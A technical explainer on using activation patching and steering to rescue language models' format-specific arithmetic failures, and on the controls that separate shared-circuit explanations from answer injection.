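# Rescuing format-specific language model failures by patching or steering activations across formats

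## Format-specific failures and the two explanations for them

A large language model can answer a problem correctly in one notation or wording and get the same problem wrong in another. To find out whether the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both versions, researchers record the intermediate values it computes in the successful run, insert some of them into the failing run, and check whether the answer becomes correct.

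*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on the same 2,520 multiplications in each of three formats. In this report, a format is the way a problem or the request for its answer is presented, while the underlying problem stays the same. The model got 96.9% right as Python code, 75.4% as bare equations and 65.3% as word problems. That is 2,442 correct answers in code and 1,899 as equations, so the model got at least 543 problems right in code but wrong as equations, and these are format-specific failures. The hardest format depends on the model. The one-billion-parameter Llama got 21.0% right as equations, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code.

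There are two candidate explanations, both of which involve circuits. A circuit is the set of model components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. Under the shared-circuit hypothesis, both formats use the same circuit, but the failing format puts it in a different, worse activation state. Under the distinct-circuits hypothesis, the two formats use different circuits, and one of them fails.

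The hypotheses predict different results when activations are copied from the code run into the equation run. If the two formats share a circuit, the values its components took in the code run should also work in the equation run, since everything downstream of those components is the same. Copying them across should correct the answer, and disabling the components should hurt performance in both formats. If the circuits are distinct, the components used for code play little part in equations, so overwriting them in the equation run should have little effect.

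Either prediction could fail. A patch may carry the finished answer, so that the failing run only has to output it, whichever circuit computed it. A model may also share one stage of a computation across formats but not another. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mamidanna and colleagues, who found a sparse set of attention connections that brings the operands to the end of the prompt in plain arithmetic but fails on word problems and code. Such a model could fetch the numbers in several ways and still multiply them in a single way.

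### The parts of the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the experiments involve only a few of a transformer's parts. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Naganna and colleagues chose Llama-3 models because their tokenizer gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token, so the whole answer is a single prediction.

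The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, this vector is 1,600 numbers long.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one position spreads a fixed budget of attention over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their contents to the stream. Neurons in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the other half of each layer) work on one position at a time. Neuron *i* compares the incoming vector *x* with a fixed pattern *k*ᵢ and computes

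Hᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ),

where σ is a nonlinear function. It then adds Hᵢ times a fixed output vector to the stream. "Activation" covers any of these intermediate values: a residual vector, a head's output, a single Hᵢ.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7.

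A circuit is some subset of all this, and researchers differ on how small it has to be. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, define it as a minimal subgraph. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that researchers usually claim only to have found a sufficient set, not the smallest one. The choice affects comparisons between formats, because circuits that include unnecessary components are more likely to overlap.

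### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies activations from a donor run into a target run. For a format-specific failure, the donor run uses the format that works.

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the target prompt, untouched, and note the output.
3. Run the target prompt again, and at a chosen layer and position replace the activation with the saved one.
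4. Let the remaining layers compute from the altered value, and compare the new output with the one from step 2.

Patching does not change the model's weights. A patch produces a rescue if the target run now gives the correct answer and did not before. The size of the patch affects how much of the target run remains. Replacing fifty neurons preserves nearly all of it, but replacing the entire residual vector at the final position removes everything the run had built up there, so later layers can access the target prompt only through attention to earlier positions.

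Copying activations from a successful run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Copying from the failing run into the successful one, or noising, tests whether the activations were necessary, and the two tests can identify different components. Their toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by producing "Prize". If the failing prompt contains random words instead, patching only the neuron restores the answer, because its value in the successful run already depends on what the head copied. Patching only the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. A rescue at a late layer therefore doesn't show which earlier step went wrong in the failing run.

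Steering adds to the target's activation where patching overwrites it:

h′ = h + a·v

Here *h* is the residual vector at a chosen layer and position, *v* is the steering vector and *a* is a number that sets the strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed *v* from as little as one pair of prompts, for example the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate". More often researchers average over many pairs:

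v = (1/N) Σ (h_donor − h_target)

With a single pair, *a* = 1 and the same site, the formula gives h_target + (h_donor − h_target) = h_donor, which is a patch. Steering differs from patching because it averages h_donor − h_target over many problems. Averaging tends to cancel what is specific to each problem and leave what consistently separates the two formats.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between studies. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps each vector at its raw length, so *a* = 2 means twice the average difference. If another study rescales its vectors first, the same number means something else. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector also depends on the state it is added to. A strength that works on equations may therefore not work on word problems.

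### Measuring a rescue

The simplest measure is the recovery rate, the share of previously failed target runs that an intervention makes correct. If a patch corrects 400 out of 500 failed equations, the recovery rate is 80%. This rate doesn't count correct answers that the intervention makes wrong. If the same kind of patch made the model fail one in ten of the 1,899 equations that Llama-3-8B already solved, about 190 correct answers would be lost and the net gain would fall to about 210.

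The recovery rate is also all-or-nothing. A patch that brings the right answer from far behind to just behind scores zero. For partial effects researchers use logits. Write LD for the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. The normalised logit recovery, in the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use, is

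(LD_patched − LD_target) / (LD_donor − LD_target),

so that 0 means no change from the target run and 1 means full restoration to the donor's level. Say the correct product is 84 and the failing run answered 74. In the donor run 84 leads by 4 logits, in the target run it trails by 2, and after the patch it leads by 1. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. Provided no third number scores higher, the recovery rate counts this half-restoration as a complete success. A weaker patch that left 84 trailing by half a logit would score 0.25 on one measure and nothing on the other.

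Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference to the alternatives, but they warn that it can rise just because a patch has damaged the model and lowered the logit of a wrong answer to which the model had assigned a high probability. They advise checking the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately.

Naganna and colleagues report a measure with a confusingly similar name, the "normalized logit". It is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit in the output, so it equals 1 when the correct answer ranks first. If the correct answer's logit is 18 and the highest is 20, the value is 0.9. This ratio needs more care than the difference-based measure because logits have no natural zero. Adding 80 to every logit would raise the ratio to 0.98 without changing the model's predictions.

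### When the two prompts are in different formats

Patching was developed on pairs of nearly identical prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" share a template and differ in one fact, so the patch traces that fact. In a cross-format pair, the answer is the same and almost everything else differs. Heimersheim and Nanda mention an early related case, patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum into the English one to find where a model stores the language of the prompt. A code-to-equation patch likewise moves everything that distinguishes code from equations at that site, whether or not it has to do with multiplying. In the landmark example, the wrong answer in the logit formula is the correct completion of the other prompt ("Rome"), but in a cross-format rescue it has to be the mistake that the target run made.

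The most practical difficulty is matching token positions across formats. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping key words for others of equal token length, so that the fifth token in one prompt corresponds to the fifth in the other. But "12*7=" and a story about twelve trays of seven rolls have no such correspondence. Haklay and colleagues treat this as a general problem of circuit analysis and describe three ways around it. Researchers can generate every prompt from one template, match a handful of tokens with the same role by hand, or label whole spans by role, as they propose. Their method labels both "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another as the subject, despite their different lengths. Ignoring position can change which connections appear most important. When Haklay and colleagues pooled each connection's importance over positions in GPT-2 small, letting positive and negative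 scores cancel, 17.1% of the top one per cent of connections changed, against 3.9% in a control that varied only the data.

Naganna and colleagues align the prompts for the three arithmetic formats at the final token. This is a sound choice because the model produces the answer there in every format. However, it limits the patch to information that has reached the final position and leaves out the positions where the model first processes the operands.

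Patching may also give the target run activations that it could never have had otherwise. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. If natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, with a donor at (r, 0) and a target at (0, r), copying only the donor's first coordinate into the target gives (r, r), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activate pathways that the model never uses on ordinary input, and these can yield the expected answer.

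*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examines how often interventions succeed through mechanisms the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew which successful interventions relied on them. Measuring the distance from a patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour did not help identify these false successes, and on a pronoun task it did worse than chance. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject–verb agreement for one optimised intervention, which Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the directions that normally carry the information. All their prompt pairs stay within one format, so the low figures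 for GPT-2 and Pythia may not carry over to patches from code into prose.

Crediting a rescue to single components is also harder when the original activation and the one patched in are far apart. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the measured effect of patching one component includes an interaction term, which reflects how much that effect depends on the state of all the other components. The term grows with the distance between the two activations. It is probably small for prompts that differ by one word, but there is less reason to expect this for prompts that share only their answer.

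### Origins, and a first repair

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for separating a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to gender bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), with individual neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a variant to locate factual recall, and Wang and colleagues used patching to trace a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. In this task, if a text introduces Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", the model should continue with "Matthew". Some heads detect the repeated name, "inhibition heads" steer attention away from it, and "mover heads" copy the remaining name.

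*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) then tested whether the same circuit serves another task. The larger GPT-2 Medium was given descriptions of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. It always named one of the three colours, but named the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same as in the names task. A task about plausible end years for a war shared only 22% of its components with the colours task, so two tasks don't always overlap this much. The inhibition heads were also active on the colours task, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike.

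Merullo and colleagues manually forced three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, to split their attention between the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% on 1,000 examples, correcting 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) without causing new mistakes. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and intervening on the negative mover alone raised it to 78.1%.

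This was a repair between two tasks, without a donor run, and the accuracy figures are weaker evidence of a shared circuit than they appear. The experimenters had to know which two of the three colours were wrong, and therefore which one was right. The negative mover head's share of the gain can be explained without a shared circuit, since the head suppresses whichever colours the experimenters made it attend to. The change in the mover heads, which the experimenters did not alter, is harder to explain that way. After the intervention on the inhibition heads, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours (8.7% less on average) and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer, as the circuit from the names task predicts.

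Merullo and colleagues also suggest a possible reason why GPT-2 Medium does not do this unaided. The information about which object the question concerns may form only after the layers containing the inhibition heads have run. In that case, the model has the right components for the colour task, but the inhibition heads cannot use that information.

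## How a patch can carry the answer, and which controls detect it

The model has usually computed the answer by the late layers of a successful run, so a patch taken from those layers may carry the answer into the failing run. A rescue that works this way is an answer injection and doesn't help decide between the two hypotheses.

Injection is easy to cause deliberately. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) experimented on Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its input through the same stack of layers up to four times. Merin found the directions in the residual stream that encode the answer to a word problem, and replaced one problem's values along those directions with another's. After the third pass, this made the model write the other problem's digit instead in 90% of 2,000 pairs.

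### A toy case

Suppose a model solves 28+47 in code but answers 65 when it gets the bare equation. In the equation run, 65 has a logit of 6, the correct answer 75 has a logit of 5, and 61 has a logit of 1. Suppose also that a patch from the code run does nothing except add 4 to the logit of the donor's answer. Every rescue in this example is then an answer injection by construction. The logits after various patches are:

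| Donor | Logit of 65 | Logit of 75 | Logit of 61 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 1 | 65 |
| Matched: 28+47 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 75 |
| Mismatched: 20+41 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Same answer: 30+45 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 75 |
| Average of 100 donors with 100 different answers | 6.04 | 5.04 | 1.04 | 65 |

The matched donor rescues the target and the mismatched donor does not, because 61 only reaches 5. The patch in this toy case just delivers a number, but if a study recorded only the recovery rate, the difference between donors would look like evidence that the patch restores the computation for this particular problem.

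The recovery rate would not reveal the injection with a stronger patch either. If the patch added 6 logits instead of 4, the mismatched donor would make the model answer 61, and the recovery rate would still be zero because 61 is also wrong. Researchers therefore have to score the donor's own answer. In the toy case, the mismatched donor adds 4 logits to 61, as much as the matched donor adds to 75, and raises the odds of 61 relative to 65 about 55-fold.

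Measuring both the donor's answer and the target's takes little extra work. The logit difference that Zhang and Nanda recommend was originally the logit of the donor's answer minus that of the target's, and here it would move from −5 to −1. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), which examines a transformer on a three-variable task, also counts how often the patched output matches the donor's answer and how often it matches the target's original one.

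If 61 does not rise, that is evidence against injection. If it does rise, injection is only one possible explanation, because a patch that delivered the operands 20 and 41 would also raise 61 if the target run added them. Other controls are needed to determine whether the patch carried the sum or the operands.

A mismatched donor that made the model answer 75 would be good evidence against injection, since a run on 20+41 should not encode 75. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses mismatched donors for this reason. Its donor prompts follow the same rule as the target but contain different tokens, so a rescue that still works must come from content that does not depend on the tokens. The paper also requires matched donors to do better than mismatched ones before crediting the circuit. This requirement does not rule out injection, because matched donors would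 also do better if they were injecting the answer.

Researchers can also keep the donor prompt and change the target. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) takes activations from a prompt that states a constraint and patches them into two others, one where the constraint applies and one without it. To pass, the patch must raise the log-probability of the right answer relative to a tempting shortcut by more than 1 nat (1 logit) in the first prompt, and shift that same quantity by at most 1 nat in the second. A patch that only pushed up one answer would tend to do so in both prompts and fail.

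Patching randomly chosen neurons, a common control, cannot rule out injection. If fifty neurons together supply the 4 logits in the toy case, 0.08 each, then fifty neurons drawn at random from a layer with thousands will probably include few or none of them. Patching the random set would then leave 75 near 5, and recovery would be close to zero even though the original rescue was an injection. The control shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not what the chosen neurons carry.

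The usual way of choosing neurons increases this concern. Naganna and colleagues rank neurons by how much replacing each one's activation changes the probabilities of the competing answers, and a neuron that writes out the finished answer would rank high. Their transfer experiments include matched donors, mismatched donors and random neurons, but they measure only the share of corrected predictions and the logit of the correct answer. Neither measure would show whether 61 had become more likely.

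### Donors with the same answer

A donor with different operands but the same answer, 75, tests whether the answer alone can explain the rescue. In the toy case, 30+45 rescues the target just as 28+47 does. If a real patch behaved this way, the rescue would not require anything specific to 28 and 47, and injection would be the simplest explanation. If only 28+47 worked, the patch would have to contain something about the problem itself.

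A patch from a same-answer donor may also succeed because it carries a partial result. Some of the neurons that Naganna and colleagues study respond to a property of the result, such as its range or its remainder after division. A state that encodes "between 70 and 80", for example, is common to 30+45 and 28+47 but is only a step towards the answer. Success with a same-answer donor therefore cannot show whether the patch carried a partial result or the finished answer.

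Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used same-answer pairs to find out which parts of a model carry the result. They patched the output of one MLP or attention block at a time between questions such as the sum of 25 and 7 and the sum of 14 and 18, both 32, and compared the effects with those for pairs whose answers differed. In the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, the MLPs at the last token around layers 19 and 20 had a large effect when the answers differed and a far smaller one when they were the same. The early MLPs at the operands kept their effect in both cases, as did the attention blocks at the last token, where layer 13 contributed most.

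This suggests that attention brings the operands to the last token, where the MLPs compute the result. A patch of late MLP activations at the last token is therefore especially likely to carry a finished answer. Naganna and colleagues patch late MLP neurons there, although in a different model.

Stolfo and colleagues' result has to be read differently in a rescue, because they were not repairing failures. When both runs would output 32, patching a component that carries only the answer changes little, so a small effect identifies it. In a rescue, the target run would output a wrong answer, so patching such a component would correct it. A cross-format version of the control would use 30+45 in code as the donor for the failed equation 28+47 and compare its recovery rate with that of the matched donor.

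Merin's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B show what same-answer pairs can miss when the model solves both problems. The prompts define an inner sum and use it in an outer one, and the model has to answer directly. For example, 2+(3+1) and 3+(2+1) both equal 6. If a patch carries the inner sum of the second problem, 3, into the first, the model should compute 2+3 and answer 5. Neither problem has that answer, so a patch that only carried over the second problem's answer could not produce it.

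Merin replaced the entire residual stream at the five positions between the inner sum and the token before the answer, after every layer. The predicted answer appeared in at most 0.3% of pairs, against 88–90% when Merin patched the operand that differed. However, this test could not detect a finished answer carried at those five positions, because both answers were 6. When Merin repeated the patch on pairs with different answers, the model gave the partner's answer in about 8% of them, which is a weak effect.

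### Averages over many answers

Averaging removes the answer from the patch. In the last row of the table, each of the hundred donors adds 4 to its own answer, so the average adds only 0.04 to each, and 65 still leads by 1. At five times the strength, the average would add 0.2 to each answer, and 65 would still lead by 1. If an averaged patch does rescue the target, it must be supplying something other than the finished answer.

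This only works if the donors' answers are balanced. In the toy case, the averaged patch becomes an injection once the share of donors that answer 75 exceeds the share that answer 65 by more than 25 percentage points, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. That can easily happen in tasks with only a few possible answers. A simple precaution is to exclude donors that share the target's correct answer.

When an averaged patch fails, the result is hard to interpret, because averaging removes the operands along with the answer. Suppose the equation run fails because it represents 47 poorly. The patch then needs to supply the donor's representation of 47, but little of that survives in an average over a hundred problems. The averaged patch would therefore fail even if both formats used the same circuit, just as it would if the original rescue had worked by injecting the answer.

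Averaged vectors transfer between wordings on some tasks. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed steering vectors by averaging activations over 15 prompts with correct worked examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without any. Nadaf then added each vector to the activations on prompts in another template, for example moving a vector from "The opposite of {X} is" to "antonym({X}) =". For the best tasks, including antonyms, plurals and past tenses, changing the template lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

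A single injected answer could not explain this, because the same vector works for many different words. But these tasks apply one rule to every word, so the vector only has to convey the rule. In the toy case, the model's answer to 28+47 is off by a single carry, so it is presumably already adding. A vector that conveys "add these numbers" might therefore not help.

### Patching before the answer exists

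Researchers can also copy activations from before the model has computed the answer, instead of removing the answer. They must first estimate the answer onset, the first layer at which the answer can be read from the activations or transferred by patching them. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) intervened on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layers 20 and 21, because the answer onset was layer 22. Shan defined the onset as the first of two consecutive layers at which transfer reached half its maximum, so the layers just before it may already carry a weaker form of the answer.

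Naganna and colleagues located the onset in Llama-3-8B with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value from the activations. The probe's accuracy first exceeded 50% at layer 19 in all three formats. They transferred neurons from layer 16 upwards, so all the eligible layers except 16, 17 and 18 are at or after the onset.

Probes and patching can give different results about where information is. Merin tested whether the last token of a prompt still carries a digit from the question. Ordinary probes read the digit with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27 in four models (chance is 0.10). When Merin compared prompts that differed only in that digit, the average accuracy was 0.79 or higher in every model. So a probe can miss information that is present, and an onset estimated from it may be too late.

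A probe can also decode an answer at layers where patching does not transfer it. Merin had Qwen2.5-7B complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". At the last token, a probe could decode the country with an accuracy of at least 0.92 from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the entire residual stream there had no effect up to layer 20. The layer where patching starts to transfer the answer is therefore more useful for ruling out injection than the layer where a probe starts to decode it.

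Choosing the position of a patch can rule out a copied answer more strictly than choosing its layer. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so at the token "28" in "28+47" no layer has any information about 47. Activations copied from that position cannot contain the sum, and if they rescue the equation, the target run must have done the addition itself. The rescue would show that the equation run's own mechanism can use the code run's representation of 28. One would expect this if the two runs shared a circuit, but it doesn't prove that the code run adds with the same components.

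Mismatched donors make this test more informative. For example, researchers could take the activations for "20" from a run on 20+41 and use them to replace those for "28" in a run on 28+47. If the model computes with the patched activations, its output should move towards 20+47 = 67, which differs from both the donor's answer (61) and the target's original answer (75).

*Represented Is Not Computed* applies similar reasoning to the information that attention reads from a single position. Patching this information moved the model's output to the donor's answer when the donor differed in the variable D, but not when it differed in either of the other two variables, N and B. A finished answer should have transferred in all three cases, so the patch must have carried information about D instead.

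### Removing the answer from the patch

Another option is to subtract the answer from the patch directly. Let Δ be the donor's activation minus the target's, and let *u* be a vector of length 1 in the direction that encodes the answer. The reduced patch is

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · u) u.

If the toy patch only moved the activation along *u*, Δ′ would be zero and the model would still answer 65. A real patch that rescues the target after this subtraction must contain something besides the component along *u*. The remainder could still encode the answer, because a model may represent a value along several directions, or in a way that no single direction captures.

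The same subtraction can remove other information that a patch carries. In one of Merin's experiments, the model wrote out an intermediate value before giving its answer. Patching the directions for that value changed what the model wrote in 30% of pairs. After Merin removed the directions for a digit copied from the question, this fell to 2%. Most of the apparent effect of the intermediate value had come from the copied digit.

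Subtraction can also remove what the researchers want to test. When Merin removed both the copied digit and the answer in problems without written steps, only 35–54% of the intermediate value's own directions remained. In small transformers known to use the value, this form of the test was reliable only when at least 55% remained. If a rescue disappears after the subtraction, the patch may have been an injection, or the subtraction may have removed too much.

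### Adding nothing but the answer

Researchers could also run the reverse comparison, adding only the answer to the failing run and measuring how much of the rescue this reproduces. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual vector. Researchers could add a multiple of the output vector for "75", scaled so that the logit for "75" rises as much as it does with the real patch. If this corrects as many failures as the patch, the recovery rate is no evidence that the patch did anything else. If the patch corrects more, it has some further effect.

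This is still a proposal for cross-format rescues, but Merin ran a similar experiment on the two-step problems. Patching in the entire residual stream from another problem just before Qwen2.5-7B answers makes it give the other problem's answer in 85% of pairs. Patching only the directions that encode the answer does so in 46%. Much of a patch's success at that position could therefore come from transferring the answer alone.

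Studies of steering vectors also provide precedents. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) converts vectors that induce a task, such as turning singulars into plurals, into scores over the vocabulary. For most tasks, the top tokens were possible outputs, such as plural nouns. New vectors built to reproduce only those top tokens usually worked less well than the originals. *AlgoTrace* (2025) repeats the test on vectors extracted from reasoning, using the top 100 tokens. The rebuilt vectors had a smaller effect in almost all cases.

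Nadaf's vectors mostly converted to incoherent lists of tokens, even when they steered the model with over 90% accuracy. The tokens in the 2023 paper were plural nouns, but the top tokens don't explain the effect in either case.

These results only partly rule out injection in a rescue. The vectors in the function-vector experiments are averages over many examples, so they were unlikely to contain one finished answer anyway. Converting a vector to tokens can also produce an incoherent list even if the vector contains the answer, since later layers may translate it. Nadaf examined ten combinations of task and model in which steering worked but this conversion could not recover the answer from the model's intermediate activations. A small nonlinear classifier could recover it in five of them.

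Turner and colleagues discuss a similar objection to steering. A vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", taken at layer 20, might work only because it still contains the two words' input embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to represent them. Adding only the difference between the two embeddings would test this.

### Asking for the answer in another code

If researchers ask for the result of 28+47 in words, the toy patch still adds 4 to "75", but the correct output starts with "seventy", so a rescue can't come from raising the donor's output token. The researchers also need to check that the unpatched model still fails when it has to answer in words, because the new request itself changes the format.

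The patch might still carry the number 75 in an abstract form, which later layers convert into whichever code the prompt requires. Giving the target a different problem rules this out as well, because the donor's answer is then wrong in either code. Shan changes both the code and the problem, adding the difference between two operations on numbers to a target that works with letters and starts from a different place in the sequence.

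### Random vectors, self-patches and held-out problems

The remaining controls protect against mistakes other than injection. In the toy target, 75 is only 1 logit behind 65, so any disturbance that lowers 65 by more than 1 logit relative to 75 counts as a rescue, even if it has nothing to do with arithmetic. To estimate how often this happens, researchers patch in random vectors with the same norm (length) as the real ones.

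Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied activations from runs with written-out reasoning into runs that had to answer directly. When they replaced the activations behind the successful patches with random vectors of the same norm, 20.7% of the patches still produced the correct answer, so about a fifth of the successes did not depend on what the donor run had computed. The rest needed more than a disturbance of the right size, but this control cannot show whether they injected the answer, because a random vector contains no answer.

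Random vectors had the opposite effect in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026). Zhang and Xin translated a small model's activations into the activation space of a larger model, which had to answer multi-step questions. The larger model's accuracy was 8.8% on its own and zero with random vectors of the usual norm. Replacing its activations with translated ones reduced accuracy to 0.3%, and rescaling these to the right norm only raised it to 0.8%. Since the transfer failed, there was no gain to check against the random vectors, but they do show that an activation with a normal norm can still destroy a model's performance.

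A self-patch replaces a run's activations with themselves, so the output should not change. Zhang and Xin's self-patch reproduced the 8.8% exactly. Shan ran four such checks, including adding a vector of zeros and replacing an activation with a saved copy of itself. These checks can reveal a fault in the patching code, but not what any other patch contains.

Held-out problems guard against chance successes. If researchers try many layers, neurons and strengths and report the best combination, its recovery rate will be partly luck. Nadaf, for example, reports the best accuracy over all layers and at least eight strengths, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower. Mehrafarin and colleagues count a problem as recoverable if any one of many patches solves it, which inflates success further. Shan fixed the layers and candidate operations on one set of data before looking at a second. Of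 the five candidates that passed on the first set, only one passed on the second.

Answer injection would pass this test, because a patch that carries the donor's answer works just as well on new problems. Researchers testing a steering vector should therefore hold out answers as well as problems. If the vector corrects 28+47 and none of the donors used to build it had the answer 75, the answer cannot have come from one of them.

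## Arithmetic as equations, word problems and code

Naganna and colleagues tested which of the two hypotheses holds for arithmetic. They used three base models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They concluded that the same neurons do the arithmetic in every format, and that a format-specific failure occurs when these neurons are in the wrong activation state. They have good evidence that the formats share neurons in the later layers, but their explanation of the failures rests on a patching experiment whose results could also come from answer injection.

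### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

The neurons they study come from an earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025), which traced basic arithmetic in language models to a sparse set of MLP neurons. Each neuron implements a simple heuristic, responding to a numerical pattern in the problem and raising the logits of answers that fit the pattern. For example, the output vector of one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". Other neurons promote results within some range, or results that leave a certain remainder after division. The model answers with the number that these neurons together promote most, which is why this is known as the "bag of heuristics" account.

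In the earlier toy problem, 28+47, the model correctly answers 75 in code but answers 65 in the bare equation. Suppose that in the code run one neuron adds 2 logits to every number from 70 to 79, and another adds 2 to every number ending in 5. Only 75 gets both, so the model answers 75, although neither neuron boosts 75 alone. In the equation run, a neuron for 60 to 69 fires instead of the one for 70 to 79, so the model answers 65.

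Copying all three activations from the code run into the equation run would correct the answer. This could count as restoring a shared circuit to its proper state or as injecting the answer, since the two active neurons jointly specify 75. Both descriptions fit when the patched neurons promote results, so a high recovery rate can't distinguish between them.

### Finding neurons that all three formats use

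Each prompt poses one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division problem as an equation, Python code or a short word problem, with quotients rounded down to an integer. Every prompt ends where the model's next token should be the whole answer. For each operation and format, Naganna and colleagues took 200 problems that the model solved, with answers as varied as possible. They used 100 to select neurons and kept 100 for testing. The division answers were less varied (only about 96 different ones in the equation format), and they advise caution about the division results.

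They considered only MLP neurons at the final token, from layer 16 upwards. To score a neuron, they ran the model on a problem with the answer *r*, replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a second problem with the answer *r*′, and calculated the indirect effect:

IE = ½ · ( [P\*(r′) − P(r′)] / P(r′) + [P(r) − P\*(r)] / P\*(r) )

P and P\* are the probabilities of an answer before and after the replacement. Suppose the first problem is 28+47 and the second is 20+41. If the replacement lowers the probability of 75 from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises the probability of 61 from 0.01 to 0.02, the indirect effect is ½ · (1 + 0.2) = 0.6.

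Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 MLP neurons per layer, too many to patch one by one on every problem. Naganna and colleagues therefore began with attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a gradient:

IE ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

Here *a*_clean and *a*_corrupt are the neuron's activations on the first and second problems, and *m* is the indirect-effect score. The gradient ∂m/∂a is how fast the score changes as the activation changes, and it can be computed for all neurons at once. They ranked neurons by the mean estimate plus one standard deviation, kept the top 2,000 in each layer, actually patched each of these, and kept the best 200.

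This gave them a separate ranking for each format. The shared neurons are those among the top *k* of their layer in all three rankings. Overlap is the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one. It was largest when the lists had about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it shrank as the lists grew. Chance can't explain the overlap, since three random lists of 50 from a layer of 14,000 would almost never have a single neuron in common.

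### Keeping only the shared neurons, and removing them

Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the shared neurons matter to the calculation. In the keep-only test, they replaced every other MLP neuron from layer 16 upwards with its average activation over a separate set of problems. In the knockout test, they did this to the shared neurons and left the rest alone. They scored both tests by faithfulness:

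Faithfulness = (nl_circuit − nl_bad) / (nl_good − nl_bad)

"nl" stands for normalized logit, the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. "Good" is the untouched model, and "bad" is the model with all attention heads and MLP neurons set to their averages.

For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to that of the full model. Multiplication and division needed more neurons to reach that level. Knocking out the shared neurons lowered faithfulness quickly, while knocking out random sets of the same size had little effect.

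High faithfulness doesn't guarantee correct answers. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, so the normalized logit is 0.95. If the normalized logit is 1 for the untouched model and 0.2 for the fully ablated one, faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, but the model still answers wrongly. The keep-only test also left every attention head and all the earlier MLPs intact, so it shows only that the shared neurons suffice for the late MLPs' part of the computation. Naganna and colleagues make the same restriction.

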